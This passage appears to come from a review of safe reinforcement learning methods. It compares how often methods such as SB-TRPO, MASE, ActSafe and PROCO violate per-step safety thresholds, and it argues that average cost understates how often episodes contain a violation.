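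Average cost is a poor measure of how well the threshold holds. On the Swimmer task, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87, compared with 0.14 for CUP, one of its baselines. But SB-TRPO had a violation in only 2% of episodes, compared with 10% for CUP. Its average cost was higher because its violations were much larger. On Car Goal, SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would meet the usual Safety Gym limit of 25, although a third of its episodes contained a violation.

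The next table therefore counts any unsafe step as a violation, even where the experiment allowed some.

| Method and test | When safety counted | Violations of a threshold at every step |
|---|---|---|
| MASE, grids | during training | none |
| MASE, Safety Gym | during training | in at least 31% (Point) and 79% (Car) of episodes, by the published formulas |
| ActSafe, pendulum | during training | none in ten episodes |
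| ActSafe, images | after the warm-up | no rate given, since the budget allows 25 per episode |
| SB-TRPO | after training | in 0% to 34% of episodes, depending on the task |
| PROCO with FISOR | after training on recordings | on at least 15 of 17 tasks |

The figure for PROCO comes from the average costs, which round to zero on only two tasks. "Safe" in its experiments therefore mostly means few violations rather than no violations.

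The agents without violations worked on small problems, a grid of 400 cells and a single pendulum. Ten safe episodes are also weak evidence, because if each episode had a 25% chance of a violation, a run of ten would still have none about 6% of the time.
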